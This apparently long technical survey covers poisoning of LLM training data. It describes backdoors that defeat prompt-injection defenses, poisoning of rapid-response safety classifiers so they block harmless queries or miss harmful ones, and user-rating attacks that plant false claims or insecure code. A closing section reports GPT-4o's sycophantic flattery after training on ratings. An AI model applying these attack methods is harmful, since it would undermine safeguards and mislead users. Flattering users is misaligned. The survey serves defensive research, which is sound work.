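The defense worked well against injections written by hand. On two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama and Mistral, these succeeded at most 2 percent of the time, compared with up to 96 percent without the defense. It worked less well against GCG, an algorithm that uses the model's gradients to search for text that makes an injection succeed. GCG still succeeded 58 percent of the time on Llama.

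Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues blame the objective. It raises the probability of the right response but has no term for the wrong one, and a language model has so many possible responses that raising one does little to lower another. SecAlign adds the missing term. Each input gets a second response, y⁻, which answers the injected instruction. That instruction came from another example in the dataset, so its answer is already there, and nobody has to write or label anything. The objective is DPO:

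L_SecAlign = Σ −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x)/π_SFT(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x)/π_SFT(y⁻ | x)] ),

where π_SFT is the model before this training. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the strongest attack in their tests succeeded 8 percent of the time against SecAlign and 45 percent against StruQ. Hand-written injections never succeeded against SecAlign.

### What large developers do now

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe using reinforcement learning to teach models the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI says in *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) that it trains its models on the four-level ranking. Training GPT-5 Mini on IH-Challenge raised its average robustness on 16 benchmarks from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Guo and colleagues also paid people to attack the model and let them keep revising their attempts. These attackers succeeded on 36.2 percent of tasks before the training and 11.7 percent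 after it. OpenAI calls the trained version an internal model.

Anthropic rewards Claude for recognizing and refusing to follow instructions injected into simulated web content. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, several of them at Meta, used an improved version of SecAlign to build an open 70-billion-parameter model.

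Models also learn the instruction hierarchy from data that nobody designed to teach it. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that chat logs and agent transcripts label each message with a role, and that the assistants in them almost always follow the system message. Whoever writes such transcripts has some influence over the hierarchy that models learn.

StruQ, SecAlign and the five-level hierarchy in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) all draw on a cleaned-up copy of Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. An attacker who could edit that dataset could write an example whose supposedly correct response already obeys an instruction hidden in its data. The developer's code would still decide which response in a SecAlign pair counts as preferred.

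### A backdoor in the SFT data

*Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who poisons the SFT data that comes before the hierarchy data, without changing the hierarchy data itself. The attacker might publish a useful dataset with some bad examples in it or work as an annotator. Each poisoned input contains two ordinary instructions, one of them marked with a trigger, and the response answers only the marked one. Later, the attacker puts the trigger and a new instruction on a web page and waits for the model to read it.

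Each poisoned example pairs a harmless instruction with a good answer, so a content filter that might have caught Sanderson's poisoned refusals would have nothing to flag here. Chen, Li and colleagues tried filters that flag text to which a language model assigns low probability, but these failed too. On average, the model assigned higher probability to the poisoned inputs than to the clean ones.

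They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B on 100,000 examples, 2 percent of them poisoned. They then trained each model on about 20,000 clean hierarchy examples, using either StruQ or SecAlign. In the phishing test, the injected instruction is to output the address of a fake website, and the attack succeeds if that address appears in the response. The table compares the most successful of five ordinary injection methods with the triggered injection on 500 test inputs.

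| Model | Defense | Best ordinary injection | Triggered injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | None | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | StruQ | 25.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | SecAlign | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 71.2% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 7.0% | 96.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Llama3-8B | None | 100% | 100% |
| Llama3-8B | StruQ | 39.4% | 100% |
| Llama3-8B | SecAlign | 0.0% | 98.2% |

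The SecAlign models resisted ordinary injections almost perfectly, so a developer who tested one with only those attacks would conclude that the defense had worked and miss the backdoor. A test of general ability would not reveal the backdoor either, since scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by no more than half a percentage point.

The backdoor worked less well on other tasks. When the injected instruction asked for an advertisement, SecAlign halved the success rate on Mistral but made no difference on the other two models. Chen, Li and colleagues also tried to extract a password that the system message told the model to protect. Against SecAlign, triggered injections succeeded about 60 percent of the time on all three models. Ordinary injections succeeded 51 to 56 percent of the time on Mistral, so SecAlign gave little protection there even without the trigger.

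In one example, backdoored versions of Qwen2 and Llama3 received a harmful instruction with the trigger. Qwen2 complied and Llama3 refused. A single example can't establish much, but it suggests that a model can lose its instruction hierarchy and still refuse harmful requests.

### Why clean hierarchy data leaves the backdoor in place

Chen, Li and colleagues do not test an explanation, but the most likely one is that the hierarchy examples never contain the trigger. Those examples train the model to ignore ordinary injected instructions, and the poisoned examples train it to follow the ones with the trigger. The model can learn both behaviors because, as with a refusal backdoor, the developer's examples don't contradict the exception.

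SecAlign's objective also changes the model little once the model resists ordinary injections. Let m be the expression inside σ in the DPO formula. A pair's effect on the weights is proportional to σ(−m), so it shrinks as m grows. In the original SecAlign experiments on Llama-7B, the average log-probability of the wrong response was about −140 after StruQ and −300 after SecAlign, and SecAlign did not affect that of the right response. If the undefended model started no lower than −140, training lowered the figure by at least 160. With β = 0.1, m is then at least 16, and σ(−16) is about one in nine million. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that a developer could add many more clean pairs of the same kind and barely move the weights.

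Clean training can still weaken a backdoor if its effect carries over to inputs outside the clean data. Some carryover would be expected in the phishing test, because the triggered instruction is in the data slot, where the hierarchy examples taught the model to ignore instructions. It did occur when there were only 100 poisoned examples, or 0.1 percent, and StruQ reduced the backdoor's success rate in Qwen2 from about 70 percent to 7 percent. With 500 poisoned examples, the attack worked about as well as with 2,000.

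The amount of poisoned data may explain why this result differs so much from Sanderson's, in which clean preference training removed every refusal backdoor planted only during SFT. Sanderson's backdoors came from at most 180 poisoned examples, compared with 2,000 here. The tasks and training set-ups also differed, so the comparison only suggests that the amount matters.

Hostile examples that adapt to the model might do better than fixed ones. The attacker model in IH-Challenge searches for messages that the trained model gets wrong, and a message containing the trigger would be one. But the search relies on the trained model's response to each attempt, and an arbitrary trigger phrase may have no visible effect until it is complete. Chen, Li and colleagues left OpenAI's original method out of their tests because its training data was not public. OpenAI has since released the IH-Challenge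 data, so researchers could now run this experiment.

Editing the weights did not reliably help. Chen, Li and colleagues mixed the backdoored model's weights with those of the clean pretrained model and fine-tuned the result on clean data. On Llama3, this eliminated the phishing attack, but the advertisement attack still succeeded 50 percent of the time. On the other two models, the advertisement attack succeeded over 90 percent of the time.

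### Poisoning the preference data to weaken the whole ranking

An attacker can also make a model more vulnerable to injections in general. *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called PoisonedAlign. Each poisoned example has the form of an ordinary prompt injection, with one request followed by another that tries to replace it. The attacker marks the response to the second request as the better one. This is essentially a SecAlign pair with the labels swapped, so training on it pushes the weights the opposite way.

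Shao and colleagues took 1,000 preference pairs from a public dataset, added 100 poisoned ones and trained several models with DPO. They ran injection attacks on 49 combinations of an original task and an injected one, such as detecting spam and correcting grammar. The main attack combined several standard tricks for making a model abandon its task. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its average success rose from 0.37 after clean training to 0.70 after poisoned training.

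That figure counts an attack as successful only if the model does the injected task and not the original one. A looser measure, which counts any response that does the injected task, rose by 0.15, from 0.56 to 0.71. The gap between the two measures was 0.19 after clean training and 0.01 after poisoned training, so the clean model sometimes did both tasks and the poisoned model almost never did. Much of the 0.33 increase therefore comes from the model dropping the user's task rather than obeying the attacker more often.

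The effect depended heavily on the model. With the same dataset, the strict measure rose by 0.26 for Gemma-7B but only 0.06 for Falcon-7B. Shao and colleagues suspect that models which follow instructions well are easier to corrupt this way. The attack also worked through a commercial fine-tuning service, where supervised fine-tuning on poisoned data raised the measure for GPT-4o mini by 0.17 to 0.20.

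This general weakening helps anyone who tries a prompt injection, including people who know nothing about the poisoning, whereas a backdoor helps only someone who knows the trigger. To check this, Shao and colleagues trained a model with a fixed trigger word, based on Rando and Tramèr's attack, and found that ordinary injections became no more successful.

General weakening is also easier to notice. A developer who ran a standard injection test before and after training on PoisonedAlign's data would see injections succeed nearly twice as often after it. Shao and colleagues call the attack stealthy because poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics. Chen, Li and colleagues' SecAlign models would get excellent results on the same injection test. Tools that search for backdoors are less suited to detecting PoisonedAlign. BAIT, for example,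 looks for a fixed response that a trigger produces. PoisonedAlign has no such response, so BAIT gave clean and poisoned models almost identical scores.

Training on clean hierarchy data would probably repair much of this damage, because it pairs the same kind of input with the opposite answer. Twenty thousand clean pairs should easily outweigh a hundred poisoned ones. This is a prediction, because Shao and colleagues did not test any defenses designed for prompt injection.

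### Enforcing authority in code

Some researchers think developers should not rely on the model to enforce the ranking at all. A program outside the model can track where each piece of text came from and use that to decide what the system may do. Training data cannot change the program, so a backdoor in the weights cannot change the program's decisions.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, gives every input channel a trust level, called a ring. The deployed version has four, which in descending order are the operator's instruction, the user's request, retrieved documents, and text from the web and other tools. The ring depends only on the channel, so a web page cannot promote itself by imitating a system message. If the system derives a value v from inputs u₁ to u_k, then

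ring(v) = min [ ring(u₁), …, ring(u_k) ],

and an action runs only if the lowest ring among the inputs that control it reaches a fixed threshold. A ring can rise only through a separate authorization that text cannot forge.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, along with the backdoor's trigger. A backdoored model may well output a request to forward the inbox. But the model's output is assigned the ring of the least trusted source it has read, which is the web page, so the program will not carry out the request. This works even if the program can't detect the trigger or the backdoor.

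Shkolnikov checked these rules on 8,729 combinations of labeled inputs and found none in which an untrusted input changed the operation or authorized an action. A further argument extends this result to any number of steps. The proof assumes that the operator, the program that assigns labels, the monitor that checks them and the component that carries out actions are sound. It does not assume this of the model, so it still applies if a hostile supplier trained the model to evade the defense.

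One drawback is that untrusted text can never authorize an action, even when the user wants it to. To have an assistant carry out the tasks in a shared document, the user would first have to give the document's instructions more authority, and would then be trusting everyone who can edit it.

CaMeL, a framework by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), handles more varied tasks by splitting the work between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a planning model writes a program from the trusted user request, using a restricted form of Python. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a name or a date. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

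The labels are needed because an attacker might corrupt the data without changing the plan. For example, a plan to email a report could be correct except that the recipient's address comes from a malicious web page. The policy can deny that call because of where the address came from. A simple sandbox cannot make this distinction because it either permits all email or forbids it all. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an injected prompt that sends out sensitive data in a plausible email when the sandbox permits email.

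Chen, Li and colleagues' backdoor would be hard to exploit in this system. The model that reads the web page might return a bad value, but it cannot give the planner new instructions, and the trigger never reaches the planner. A backdoor in the planner that responded to ordinary words in a user's request could still make it write a harmful plan under the user's authority, and the policy would stop only the steps that broke a rule. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also warns that some features of Python make the plans hard to analyze in advance, which prevents strong guarantees about information flow.

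### Refusal, honesty and the content of answers

Shkolnikov's proof would not have stopped the phishing attack in Chen, Li and colleagues' tests, because the model never calls a tool there. It only writes an address in its answer, and the attack depends on the user acting on it. The same is true of the link in the Slack demonstration. A developer could treat displaying a link as an action and check the link's source, but a model can also mislead a user with text alone.

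Shkolnikov can support the defense for the text of answers only with measurements. The model rewrites each untrusted input as plain statements without commands, then answers from the labeled rewrites. With an unmodified 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, this raised the share of injections that failed from 27 to 94 percent. When attackers adapted to the defense, 87 percent failed. In one case where the defense failed, the model followed an injected instruction to write a haiku instead of summarizing the relationship between two characters, as the system had asked.

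Those tests did not use a backdoored model. The results could be much worse with one, because the same model does the rewriting and would read the trigger at that step. Shkolnikov acknowledges that a hostile supplier could steer the generated text.

Refusal is even harder to enforce by checking where an instruction comes from. When someone asks how to make a weapon, the request comes from the user, who is entitled to ask questions. Rando and Tramèr's attacker types the trigger into such a request, so there is no untrusted document to give lower priority. It does help for the developer to put a safety policy in the system message, which outranks the user. Guo and colleagues found that, with such a policy in place, IH-Challenge training cut unsafe behavior from 6.6 to 0.7 percent. But the model still has to decide whether an answer violates the policy, and it learned to do that from training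 data.

Source labels can help with honesty in a limited way. Shkolnikov's system credited a fact from the web to its source in 23 of 25 test cases, and it followed the document in all 40 cases where a document and a web page disagreed. Its answer in those 40 cases is correct only if the document is, because a label records only where a statement came from. Labels also can't identify a false belief that the model acquired in training, since that belief doesn't come from any input that the program could label.

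## Safety classifiers retrained on attackers' own prompts

A developer who doesn't want to rely only on a model's own refusals can add a *safety classifier*, a second model that reads each incoming prompt and blocks the ones it classifies as harmful. Attackers keep finding jailbreaks that the classifier misses, so the developer has to keep retraining it, and the most useful new training data is those jailbreaks. Attackers therefore regularly write some of the classifier's training data.

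### How Rapid Response works

New defenses against jailbreaks often fail within hours of their release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, therefore propose repairing a defense quickly after each failure instead of trying to build one that never fails. Their best-performing version has four steps:

1. The developer checks the chat model's past answers and finds a jailbreak that got through.
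2. A language model summarizes the jailbreak's strategy and writes variants that apply it to other harmful requests.
3. The developer labels the variants unsafe, adds harmless queries from WildChat and fine-tunes the classifier on both.
4. The developer adjusts the classifier's threshold for blocking so that it refuses about as many queries as before.

Peng and colleagues retrained a safety classifier against six jailbreak strategies after seeing one example of each. On average, the attack success rate fell by 99.6 percent for new jailbreaks that used the same strategies and by 93.6 percent for altered versions of those strategies. Attacks still succeeded about 12 percent of the time when the classifier trained only on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, compared with 1.3 percent when it trained on 1,000 variants per strategy.

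According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic has a language model write many examples similar to a newly discovered jailbreak and trains a classifier on them, aiming to reinforce its defenses within days to weeks. Anthropic first used these classifiers to protect Claude Opus 4, mainly against requests for help with biological weapons. It finds jailbreaks by monitoring past conversations, paying invited researchers to report them, and hiring firms that watch public forums and black markets. An attacker could try to plant a prompt through any of these routes.

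Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier classifier. After Anthropic trained a classifier on variants of the older half, the attack success rate on the newer half fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, although deployment could take days. Anthropic doesn't describe a check for poisoned submissions in either account of rapid response, but the safeguards report is a redacted version of an internal document and may omit one.

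### Poisoning the classifier with 18 prompts

Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew about the procedure might design attacks to exploit it. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, describes such an attack. The attacker can submit jailbreaks but cannot add harmless examples or change labels. The developer labels everything derived from a submission as unsafe, so the attacker appears to have little room to do harm.

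The attack gets around this with a prompt injection aimed at the model that writes the variants. Each poisoned submission is a working jailbreak, so the developer has reason to accept it, but it also contains an instruction that makes the variant-writing model output text the attacker chose. The developer's software then labels that text unsafe and trains the classifier on it. Huang and colleagues had a language model check the submissions, and it classified 97 percent of the poisoned ones as harmful, compared with 90 percent of ordinary jailbreaks. A developer who checks only whether a submission is a real jailbreak would therefore accept most of the poisoned ones.

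The classifier in these experiments was Llama Guard 4, an open model from Meta with 12 billion parameters. Its training set had 6,000 examples, half of them harmless queries and half variants of jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues used Google's Gemini models to write the variants because GPT and Claude refused to. The jailbreaks came from three attack methods, with 300 from each, and the attacker poisoned 18 of the jailbreaks from one method. Each jailbreak had an average of 3.3 variants, so the 18 poisoned ones could produce about 60 poisoned examples, or 1 percent of the training set. This is an upper limit because the injection sometimes fails.

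To see how much the variants amplify an attack, let *R* be the number of jailbreaks from one method, *r* the number that the attacker poisoned, *S* the number of variants written from that method's jailbreaks, and *N* the size of the training set. If the injection works with probability *q*, the expected share of poisoned examples is

q · (r/R) · (S/N).

Here r/R is 6 percent and S/N is one sixth, so one submission poisons 1 percent of the training set if the injection always works. Huang and colleagues write that one submission can expand into "hundreds" of poisoned examples, but in their experiment it produced three or four. Hundreds is plausible when the developer has seen very few jailbreaks of a given type. Peng's team wrote up to 1,000 variants from a single example. If an attacker supplied that example, r/R would be 1, and one submission could poison a sixth of a training set like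 Huang's. One submission therefore has the most influence when the developer responds to the first example of a new strategy.

### When synthetic data spreads poison

Synthetic data does not always amplify poison. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained models on poisoned data, asked them ordinary questions and examined the answers as training data for a second model. Less than 0.1 percent of the answers contained the poison, because the questions rarely touched on the attacker's target topics. At most 0.24 percent of the queries in each dataset they examined were relevant to the attack. An attacker who poisoned more of the first model's data would gain little, since the developer still chose the questions.

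Liang and colleagues then designed an attack that does spread. It hides the attacker's message inside answers to unrelated questions, so the first model repeats it when answering ordinary queries. The second model became about as poisoned as the first. Rapid Response is easier to attack, because the attacker's submission itself goes into the prompt for the model that generates the data.

Rewriting can also remove poison. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase poisoned web pages in the style of Wikipedia. False claims in fluent prose survived in 65.3 percent of documents, but strings of random characters survived in only 1.2 percent. In a test with jailbreak examples, the harmful content survived 70 percent of the time and the trigger only 6.7 percent. A developer who paraphrases all training text would therefore remove many backdoors based on odd strings. Unlike Huang's attack, however,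 these texts didn't try to take control of the model doing the paraphrasing.

### Making the classifier block harmless queries

In one version of the attack, the poisoned examples are harmless queries that are labeled unsafe and share a feature, such as a subject, format or name. The classifier learns to block other queries with that feature. The table shows how often this happened when the attacker poisoned 1 percent of the training set. Without poisoning, the classifier blocked almost none of the test questions in these formats or on these subjects.

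| Target | Share of target queries blocked | Effect on similar queries |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% | 0–23% blocked in other formats |
| Questions in JSON, a data format | 100% | 0–8% blocked in other formats |
| Questions on professional law | 98% | 8–28% blocked on international law |
| Queries that mention ChatGPT | 98% | 19% blocked if they mention Claude |

Some targets were harder to block. The attack blocked 73 percent of questions on machine learning and 47 percent on high school biology. An attempt to block users' queries on any topic caused false positives on 39 to 50 percent of them, and reaching those rates required poisoning 5 percent of the training set.

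Huang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use this to make a service useless for one subject or to block mentions of a competitor. A wave of false positives could also lead the developer to raise the threshold for blocking, which would let more real jailbreaks through.

A narrow attack might be hard for the developer to notice. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer system from Anthropic that refuses 0.05 percent of production traffic. Suppose a poisoned classifier with the same refusal rate started blocking 98 percent of queries on a subject that makes up one query in 10,000. Its overall refusal rate would rise only to about 0.06 percent. Users asking about that subject would notice long before the developer saw anything unusual in the overall rate.

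The prompt injection causes most of the effect. When Huang and colleagues tried to make the classifier block the names of AI assistants without the injection, for example by including the target name in ordinary jailbreaks, the false positive rate was only 6 to 9.5 percent.

### Making the classifier miss harmful prompts

An attacker who can only add unsafe examples can still make a classifier more permissive, using what Huang and colleagues call an omission attack. The attacker picks a concept that appears in harmless queries and gets similar queries without that concept added to the training set as unsafe examples. The classifier then learns to associate the concept with safety. When the attacker later adds the concept to a harmful prompt, the classifier classifies the prompt as safe.

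A simple classifier shows why this could work. Suppose that it gives each prompt a score of s + w·c and blocks the prompt if the score is above zero. Here *s* depends on the rest of the text, *w* is the weight of the concept, and *c* is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. Training pushes the scores of safe examples below −m and those of unsafe examples above m, for some margin *m*. Now take a harmless query that contains the concept and a poisoned copy without it. Fitting both requires

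s + w < −m and s > m, so w < −2m.

The rest of the text is the same in both examples, so the classifier can tell them apart only by giving the concept a large negative weight. Adding the concept to a harmful prompt then lowers the prompt's score by more than 2m, so any harmful prompt that scored 2m or less gets past the classifier. In clean data, too, the concept may appear only in harmless queries, but jailbreaks differ from those queries in many other ways, so the classifier can tell them apart without relying much on the concept.

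Huang and colleagues propose a similar explanation as a hypothesis. One of their results suggests that the pairs in this calculation aren't strictly necessary. The attack worked when they chose a popular fictional universe as the concept, even though at most three of the harmless training conversations mentioned it, perhaps because the classifier had already learned in pretraining to associate the topic with harmless text.

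When 1 percent of the training set was poisoned, the classifier missed up to 96 percent of plain harmful requests that contained the concept the attacker had removed. When that concept was the fictional universe, it missed 87 percent, compared with 6 percent after clean training. It also missed 55 percent of jailbreaks that included the concept, compared with none after clean training. The backdoor worked even on jailbreak strategies that were in the same training set.

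The results for jailbreaks are lower than those for plain requests, but they matter more because a chat model will usually refuse a plain harmful request that gets past the classifier. Huang and colleagues measured only what the classifier missed, not whether a chat model then gave a harmful answer. Anthropic also screens the model's answers, which would give it a second chance to catch a prompt that got through.

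This backdoor would be hard to find by searching the unsafe training data for a suspicious phrase, since the poisoned examples don't contain the trigger. A developer could counter it by adding unsafe examples that contain the trigger concept, but would first have to guess which concept the attacker chose.

### Two defenses that researchers have tested

Huang and colleagues first had a small Gemini model check each submission before it reached the variant-writing model. This filter missed 10.3 percent of the poisoned prompts and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of ordinary jailbreaks. It missed 24.1 percent of the type of poisoned prompt that was hardest to detect.

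At the average rate, an attacker would have to submit about 175 poisoned prompts to get 18 past the filter, or about 75 of the type the filter misses most often. The developer would probably notice the dozens of flagged submissions, so the filter is more useful than its miss rate suggests. How the developer should handle flagged prompts is less clear. When used to remove the injection, the filter deleted the whole prompt 35 percent of the time and left traces of the injection 56 percent of the time. If the developer instead discarded every flagged prompt, an attacker could keep a working jailbreak out of the training set by adding an obvious injection to it.

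The other defense replaced the variant-writing model with Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model built with an improved version of SecAlign. The false positive rate on professional law questions fell from 98 percent to 0, but Huang and colleagues report this result only for that target and not for the omission attack. They also suspect that a model specialized for paraphrasing would resist injections better than a frontier model but write worse variants. The worse variants may matter little, since Peng and colleagues got their main results with an ordinary Llama model of the same size. In their tests, going from the weakest to the strongest variant-writing model cut the attack success rate by about 40 percent, and writing more variants helped much more.

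Huang and colleagues warn that their own attack is a weak test of both defenses. They wrote the injections by hand and did not revise them in response to the defenses, whereas other researchers have broken Meta SecAlign and several injection detectors with adaptive attacks. They believe that automated methods will be able to hijack any variant-writing model. This prediction leaves out an obstacle for outside attackers. To adapt an attack, they usually need to see how the target responds, but the developer runs the variant-writing model in private. They could practice on a public model and hope that the injection also works on the private one.

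Huang and colleagues also discuss checking the generated variants, but they didn't test it. This may be the most promising addition, because the attack depends on harmless queries being labeled unsafe, which a check could detect. A developer could ask another model whether each variant requests the harmful behavior it is supposed to. The check would also reject some good variants. When the team asked the same kind of question about ordinary jailbreaks, the model classified 10 percent of them as harmless, partly because jailbreaks often disguise their purpose. An attacker could respond by putting the target feature into harmful text, but that is similar to the attack without prompt injection, which worked much less well.

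### Does fast updating have to make poisoning easier?

Huang and colleagues argue that rapid-response systems face a "three-sided security dilemma", in which they cannot simultaneously adapt quickly to new threats, generalize well enough to stay useful for harmless queries, and resist manipulated training data.

They don't prove this, but a simple argument supports a version of it. Rapid Response is valuable because a few submissions can change how the classifier treats many new prompts. Resistance to poisoning means that a few hostile submissions cannot do that. A system that cannot tell honest submissions from hostile ones therefore can't have both properties, although a system with other information about its submissions may be able to. The SecAlign test removed the false positives on law questions without slowing the process, which suggests that at least some of the conflict comes from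 how the developer generates variants.

Review, delay and limits on each submitter might also help. Huang and colleagues tested none of these, so the best evidence comes from spam filters, where the same problem is much older. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker could ruin a popular spam filter by controlling 1 percent of its training messages. Like Huang's attacker, theirs could add only examples labeled as unwanted, in this case as spam. The attack messages contained many ordinary words, so the filter learned to treat legitimate mail as spam.

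Nelson and colleagues tested an automatic review that trained small filters with and without each new message and rejected any message that did too much damage. In a small experiment, it caught every message from a broad attack and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against attacks on one particular email because the messages used to measure the damage included nothing like the target. The same weakness would probably let Huang's narrow attacks through. Applying the method to a large classifier would also take a lot of computing. If each retraining run took 30 minutes, testing 900 submissions one at a time would take 450 hours, although a developer could run many tests in parallel or test submissions in groups.

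People could read the submissions instead. Huang's injections are long, explicit instructions to a language model, so a careful reader would probably notice them. Reading 900 submissions is manageable, but the operators of a system that collects many thousands would need to choose which ones to read. An injection found by automated search might also be harder to recognize.

Delaying the launch of a retrained classifier helps only if the developer uses the time to look for problems. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), which draws on Google's experience with Gmail, recommends first running the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic. The developer should also require it to pass a fixed set of test cases. Either check could reveal a sudden rise in blocked legal questions, for example, if someone looks at results by subject. Even then, the cause may be unclear.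 In Anthropic's test of rapid response, false positives on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Anthropic attributed this to the classifier blocking more general biology, but a small poisoning attack could look much the same.

There is probably time for such checks, since by Anthropic's figures retraining takes less than an hour but deployment can take days. However, a longer delay gives attackers more time to use the jailbreak, which keeps working until the new classifier is in place. Anthropic expects highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, and adding a day to each response would make that harder to achieve.

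**Limits per submitter.** Bursztein also recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute. Between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. A limit works well against that kind of attack, but Huang's attack needs only 18 submissions. With a limit of one per account, the attacker would need 18 accounts, and Bursztein notes that such limits have helped create a black market in accounts. The limit would be stronger in an invitation-only bug bounty program. It would not apply to jailbreaks copied from a public forum, where the developer may not know who wrote them. Whatever the source, recording which submission led to each variant would let the developer remove all the variants of a submission that turned out to be hostile.

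A developer could also use text-matching rules as temporary protection against new jailbreaks while it checks the submissions and retrains the classifier, the step that is easiest to poison. Peng and colleagues tested this simpler defense, using a language model to write the rules. After one example of each attack strategy, the rules cut the success of similar attacks more than fifteenfold, although they worked less well on altered versions. A person can read each rule before it takes effect, and adding one cannot make the existing classifier more permissive, so it offers no opening for an omission attack. Neither team tested the combination of rules and retraining against poisoning.

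## User ratings as a training signal for honesty

Far more people rate a chatbot's answers than try to break its safety classifier. Most click thumbs-up or thumbs-down without thinking about training, but a developer who trains on those ratings gives every user some influence over the model, including over what it treats as true or acceptable.

### How a rating changes the weights

A rating consists of a prompt x, a response y and a verdict f, which is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. DPO can't use it directly, because DPO needs two responses to the same prompt. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a form of preference training, works on single rated responses. Its loss on each one is

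1 − σ( f · β [ log (π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − z ] ),

where π_ref is the model before this training and z is the average of the same log ratio over the model's own responses to x. A thumbs-up makes y more likely and a thumbs-down makes it less likely.

A developer can also train a reward model to predict the ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart reactions that users can leave on its chatbot's messages. Only about 0.1 percent of messages get a heart, so the team raised the share of hearts in the reward model's training set to 10 percent. The set had a million examples, and at the natural rate its 100,000 hearts would come from about 100 million messages. If an attacker left 100 of those hearts, they would make up one in a thousand of the positive examples, even though they came from only one in a million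 of the messages.

Users choose their prompts and can ask the model to produce a particular sentence, which they can then rate. An attacker may therefore be able to teach the model more than rating alone would seem to allow.

### False claims from one user's ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker with only an ordinary account. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then rates the false one up and the true one down. After the developer trains on these ratings along with everyone else's, the model becomes more likely to produce the false statement for all users, without any trigger.

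The random choice matters because the model must produce the false statement before anyone can reward it, but if the model always produces it, training can't make it more frequent. If the model picks the false statement with probability *p*, the expected push toward it from one rated answer is at first proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest when *p* is one half. Hillel and colleagues found that GPT-5 chose the false statement 43 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-7B about 47 percent. They used GPT-5 only for this check and did not train it.

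The main experiments used KTO to train Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated responses. Of these, 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public preference dataset. The table shows how often the trained model chose the false or insecure option in multiple-choice tests, and how often it produced such content when asked an open question.

| Attacker's aim | Multiple choice | Open question |
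|---|---|---|
| Make the model believe in a fictional animal | 65%, up from 5% | No effect |
| Spread false financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No effect |
| Make code skip a security check | 53% | 60% |

For the financial news, 100 poisoned ratings were enough for a significant effect. When Hillel and colleagues mixed those 100 with 10,000 clean ratings, the success rate was still 73 percent. As in Souly's experiments on fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed.

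The open questions better reflect what users would see, since few people give a chatbot two statements and ask which is correct. The attacks on facts failed on these questions, even when 2,000 of the 5,000 ratings were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, the model gave poisoned answers 16 percent of the time. The code attack worked with only 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favor something it can already do is easier than making it assert something new. The insecure code only turns off the check of a server's identity, a shortcut that presumably appeared many times in the model's pretraining data.

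The attack's effect also depended on the training method. With DPO, it was about 11 percent on multiple-choice questions and 5 percent on open ones. This is much smaller than with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable. They did not test a reward model followed by RL, which is how OpenAI and Meta describe using ratings. An attack on facts would probably be weaker there, because the model would rarely make the false claim during RL unless prompted to. Rando and Tramèr's experience with PPO also suggests that the share of poisoned data may matter more there.

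The researchers constructed the rating logs themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that one person could do this to a commercial chatbot. The developer might discard the ratings, and the attacker's share of them would be far below 1 percent, the lowest share tested. The researchers tested no defenses. A simple filter would discard ratings of answers that mostly repeat text from the prompt, since an attacker trying to plant a false fact has to supply the false statement there. The code attack would be harder to catch this way, because its prompt only has to name a setting.

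### Sycophancy without an attacker

Ratings can make a model less honest even when every user rates in good faith. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to affirm what a user believes or wants to hear, even if it is wrong. The best-known case is the April 2025 update that trained GPT-4o on users' ratings. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, changed the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

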